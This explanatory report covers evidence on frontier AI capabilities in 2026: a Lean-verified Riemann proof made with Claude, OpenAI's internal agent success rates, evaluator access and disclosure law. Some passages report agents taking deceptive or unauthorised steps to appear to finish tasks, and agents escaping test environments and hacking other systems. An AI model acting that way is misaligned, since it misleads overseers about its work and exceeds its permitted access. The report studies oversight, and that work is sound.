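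The full hypothesis took another six weeks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked on fluid equations with Tristan Buckmaster, released a proof he had found with Claude. The Riemann hypothesis is now proved, and so is its generalisation to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

As Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. The proof itself was about 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers checked it in a day, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how:

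- Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so nobody had to rely on Anthropic's wording.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

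Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

An outsider can therefore be sure that Alpöge and Claude together produced a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* had described some earlier AI results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. The Riemann proof extends this to one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

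It is much harder to tell how much of the work was Claude's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Few people could have given that guidance. If choosing the approach was the hard part, the same model might achieve much less with an ordinary user, but if Claude would have found the approach anyway, Alpöge's help only saved time. The prompts would be better evidence of Claude's contribution than the finished proof.

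Earlier failures suggest that the problem was at the limit of what these systems could do. Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but produced a different result about the zeta function as a by-product. OpenAI had tried its own model on every open Millennium problem, including this one, and by October had got only as far as 7/8. Alpöge's guidance, a better model or more computing may have made the difference in November. The known failures set a minimum for the number of attempts, but the actual number could be far higher.

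The size of the proof does not show what it cost to produce, because a shortened version that appeared on 25 November has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. Most mathematicians also cannot yet judge how original the argument is. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. People know that the theorem is true but do not yet have a full account they can read, so it is hard to predict what other problems the same ideas could solve.

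### An enzyme and the question of who steered

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Others can look up the sequences, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work. In early October their function was still unknown.

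That month, CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

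Anthropic's answer, if accurate, rules out the most worrying explanation, but it doesn't settle how much people steered the agents. Staff who knew the field could have directed them to a promising area without ever seeing the Copenhagen work. In that case, the agents would have shown that they could search a huge amount of data quickly, but not that they could decide what was worth looking for, which is the more valuable ability in research. In both the Copenhagen and Navier–Stokes disputes, the public can see the result but not how the company reached it.

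### Why the same kind of model can fail at office work

On 17 November, three days before Alpöge released his proof, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch had given six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the staff standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

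Epoch's result and OpenAI's mathematical results are compatible, and together they don't show that the mathematics was hype or that Epoch's test was unfair. OpenAI's October release counted the problems its model solved, whereas Epoch tested whether a model could be relied on for each task it was given. Judged by Epoch's approach, the model in the October release failed on about nine problems out of ten. A system that met the required standard on 9.3% of tasks of any kind would fail all of a set of ten tasks about 38% of the time, but given 4,000 tasks it would have some 370 successes to publish.

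Checking makes an even bigger difference. A model can retry a Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, but the model or a person has to notice what is wrong with a research report. Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. If a model can't recognise the better of two reports, letting it write a hundred and choose one won't help much.

The systems also differed. OpenAI's mathematics came from a model that outsiders could not use, and Alpöge gave Claude expert help in number theory. Epoch's results therefore better indicate what an employer would get from the models it tested, but they may understate what the companies can do internally.

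Although every model failed, an average of 82% against a demanding standard suggests work that a skilled person could often correct and use, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The theorems' lack of immediate uses does not mean that the ability behind them is narrow. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

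Marcus's question about whether the ability extends beyond mathematics remains open. The Epoch study gives some support to his narrower explanation, at least for the models it tested. The mathematical results are most informative about other work that a computer can check quickly and thoroughly, such as making a program run faster while it still passes a complete set of tests. They are weaker evidence about work where people discover mistakes only after months, or where experts disagree about what counts as a good answer.

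## Models that stay inside the company: OpenAI's reports on its own research

Epoch AI could test Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own work because both models were on sale. But outsiders need a company's help to judge how it uses AI internally. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published two reports on how well AI agents do research work for its staff. They include the agents' success rate on tasks that employees actually gave them, a figure that companies rarely publish.

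### An automated research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

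The definition describes a capability but sets no standard of reliability, so a system that finished one such task in five would arguably meet it. OpenAI also chose the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result.

Some outside evidence supports the claim for work that is easy to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study covering February and March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on problems that required strategic judgement. OpenAI similarly reports that people still set the research priorities and that high-level planning makes up a tiny part of what the agents write.

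### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI published more figures on 18 November in a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The table also includes the rates for longer tasks from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Work that researchers gave to agents | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
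| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% |

These rates are better evidence of reliability than chosen successes. When OpenAI published examples of GPT-5 helping scientists, it warned that they were "not a systematic sample".

The tasks are still a selected sample, because researchers chose which ones to delegate. A researcher who expects an agent to fail will probably do the task themselves. If researchers delegated 60% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, for example, a 46% success rate would mean that agents completed about 28% of all such tasks.

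The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. Suppose agents did only the last two kinds of work in the table and always succeeded at the October rates. If monitoring grew from 20% of their work to 40%, their overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI also reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, and harder work would hide some of the agents' progress. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for these changes in the mix.

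The success rates for longer tasks are surprisingly high. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply 21% on six-hour tasks, but OpenAI reported 35%. Researchers may give agents only the long tasks that suit them, or success may depend more on the kind of work than on its length. In either case, a forecaster can't safely extend these rates to week-long projects.

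In the September report, another AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded by looking for evidence of the final outcome. OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 30% of outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The AI judge might also have accepted work that only looked finished. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorised steps to complete them, or to appear to have completed them.

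Human help also makes a large difference. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The 46% in November counts only tasks that agents completed without intervention, so the other 54% may include useful work.

An outsider can reasonably conclude that by October agents were finishing a substantial share of the short research tasks they received, and that their reliability varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI also reports some supporting evidence that doesn't depend on the automatic judge. Researchers were asking their colleagues for technical help less often in posts, and one team had stopped holding help sessions because agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting.

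It is much harder to infer how much OpenAI's research sped up overall. The company wrote that progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", because the work that agents do badly becomes the bottleneck. A commenter made the same point about METR's Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can replace that work, even instant coding can at most double their output.

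### How long models stay inside

Neither report shows how far OpenAI's best internal model was ahead of the models it was selling. Past delays between internal work and release give a rough estimate.

| OpenAI model | Earlier date | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024, public announcement | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
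| GPT-6 Astra | 20 July 2026, training already under way | September 2026 | 6 to 10 weeks |

The middle value is about four months. CAISI's comparison of American models implies a gain of 57 points a month, so four months would multiply a model's odds of success by about 3.7. If the best released model solves a task half the time, the internal model would solve it about 79% of the time. The figure would be 66% for a two-month delay and 91% for a seven-month delay.

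This estimate is crude, partly because the dates mark different stages of development. OpenAI had o3 before announcing it, and was still training Astra in July. The released version may also differ from the internal one, as it did for o3. The most serious problem is that the table can include only models that OpenAI released. A company may withhold a model because it is unusually capable or dangerous, so past releases will tend to underestimate the delay for the models that matter most to a government.

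### Computing, spending, staff and trend lines

Computing purchases are another clue, since a company that buys far more chips can train larger models or run more agents, but the total doesn't show which models use them. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing used for one stage of training fell 59% for Astra-class models and rose 17% for other models, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing and that the total fell by only about 2%, so someone who could see only the total would have missed a major change in what OpenAI was working on.

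Spending per researcher rose much faster than the success rates. By OpenAI's count, the median researcher used just over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports a similar rate of growth. The headline of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives a figure of $23,000 a day for the top researchers.

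OpenAI values this use at the prices it charges customers, which may be well above its own costs. Switching to a model priced twice as high per token would double the figure even if the agents did no more work. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the work, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

Staff can see much that outsiders can't, but their survey answers are hard to convert into a rate of progress. OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. That share is strikingly large, but the choice was hypothetical. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that a similar staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size and the framing, and cited its own research on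 how badly people estimate such effects.

Even an accurate survey answer can support very different conclusions. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise staff productivity about ten times more than it had so far to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that about a fivefold speed-up in labour would be enough. A true fourfold gain would therefore nearly double the pace by Redwood's estimate, but raise it much less by Anthropic's.

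Executives have other reasons to emphasise rapid progress, including selling products. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-5.5 a "new class of intelligence", a description that could help sell it. People who want to slow AI down also have reason to stress its speed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist accompanied the September report with a warning about the dangers of faster progress and a call for mandatory safety rules. An estimator can't assume that a safety warning is unbiased just because it has no obvious commercial purpose.

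Forecasters can avoid relying on anyone's impressions by plotting released models' scores by date and extending the trend line to guess what companies have now. But the individual scores can be very uncertain. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete, and the newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show where its ability ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that public models were becoming still harder to measure.

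Performance on benchmark tasks also differs greatly from performance in office work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported from inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmark results could still be correct, since the tasks differ. Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and an automatic check, while a researcher's request may be vague and depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down. Epoch AI similarly warns that the recent acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

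Companies have begun to publish histories of their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI released its history in November, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's on 4 December. Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they do research.

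### When a low score reflects a weak test

Companies' own tests can also make their models look weaker than they are. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on a subset of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, compared with 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6. But METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was about ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the gap may come from the scoring. Still, an outsider who saw only Anthropic's figures could easily have underestimated both models.

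Meta had used a 5% success rate on one set of cyber tests to rule out dangerous abilities, but other researchers raised the rate to 100% with better elicitation. This appears to be the same set of tests on which better tools helped GPT-4 Turbo so much.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, with a single attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. The higher score is the better guide only when a researcher can easily pick out the best attempt.

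OpenAI's internal rates avoid some of these problems because its researchers had a strong incentive to get good work from their agents. The rates may still understate the agents' best performance. A researcher with a deadline will often take over after one failure, when a second attempt or better instructions would have worked.

### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators with access to internal models and staff can check some of this. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Finding nothing is also more informative when evaluators have this access.

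METR's deepest study of research automation so far took place at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working there for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

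Readers can't check much of the evidence about models that stay inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers, which is plausible for details of how it trains models. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, so the public got an independent judgement but had to take most of the reasoning on trust.

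Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and other work. METR took no payment from the company, but it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

Private access did expose one misleading statement. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but a reader would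 be unlikely to guess 1.97 from it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR publishes after a delay. Its findings on the four companies' internal models in February and March came out in May, when the models were two months old. Government institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AISI can test models before release, but they usually depend on the developer to provide the right version and enough time. Testing just before launch also does not reveal a model that the company has used for months and does not intend to sell.

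Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further and proposes embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk staff. This would help most if the evaluators could publish what they found and the company could not withdraw their access after unfavourable findings.

### What the law requires companies to reveal

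The European Union can compel some disclosure. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

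Whether the law covers that conduct is still disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought this covered the companies' tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test counts as real-world testing once it reaches another organisation's computers, and the companies could reply that they never meant to test anything there. If those lawyers are right, the Commission's powers will be weakest over models that are not yet on the market.

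California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

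These private reports summarise the developer's own assessments. The law also addresses catastrophic risk, so a company need not report an internal model's ability at mathematics or ordinary research if it sees no such risk in it. Under SB 53, California officials can learn about a danger that a company has recognised, but they have no general right to run the model and look for one the company missed.

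### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will speak to them frankly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

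The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can approve of its staff working with an evaluator and still have rules about what they may share. METR needs sensitive information to do its work, and OpenAI has reason to keep its training methods from competitors. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would have to know what the researchers shared, what the rules said at the time and whether OpenAI had enforced them in similar cases.

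SB 53 protects some safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't clearly protect those who talk to a private evaluator such as METR. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow may therefore tell METR less than OpenAI would have permitted, and METR could not know what it had missed.
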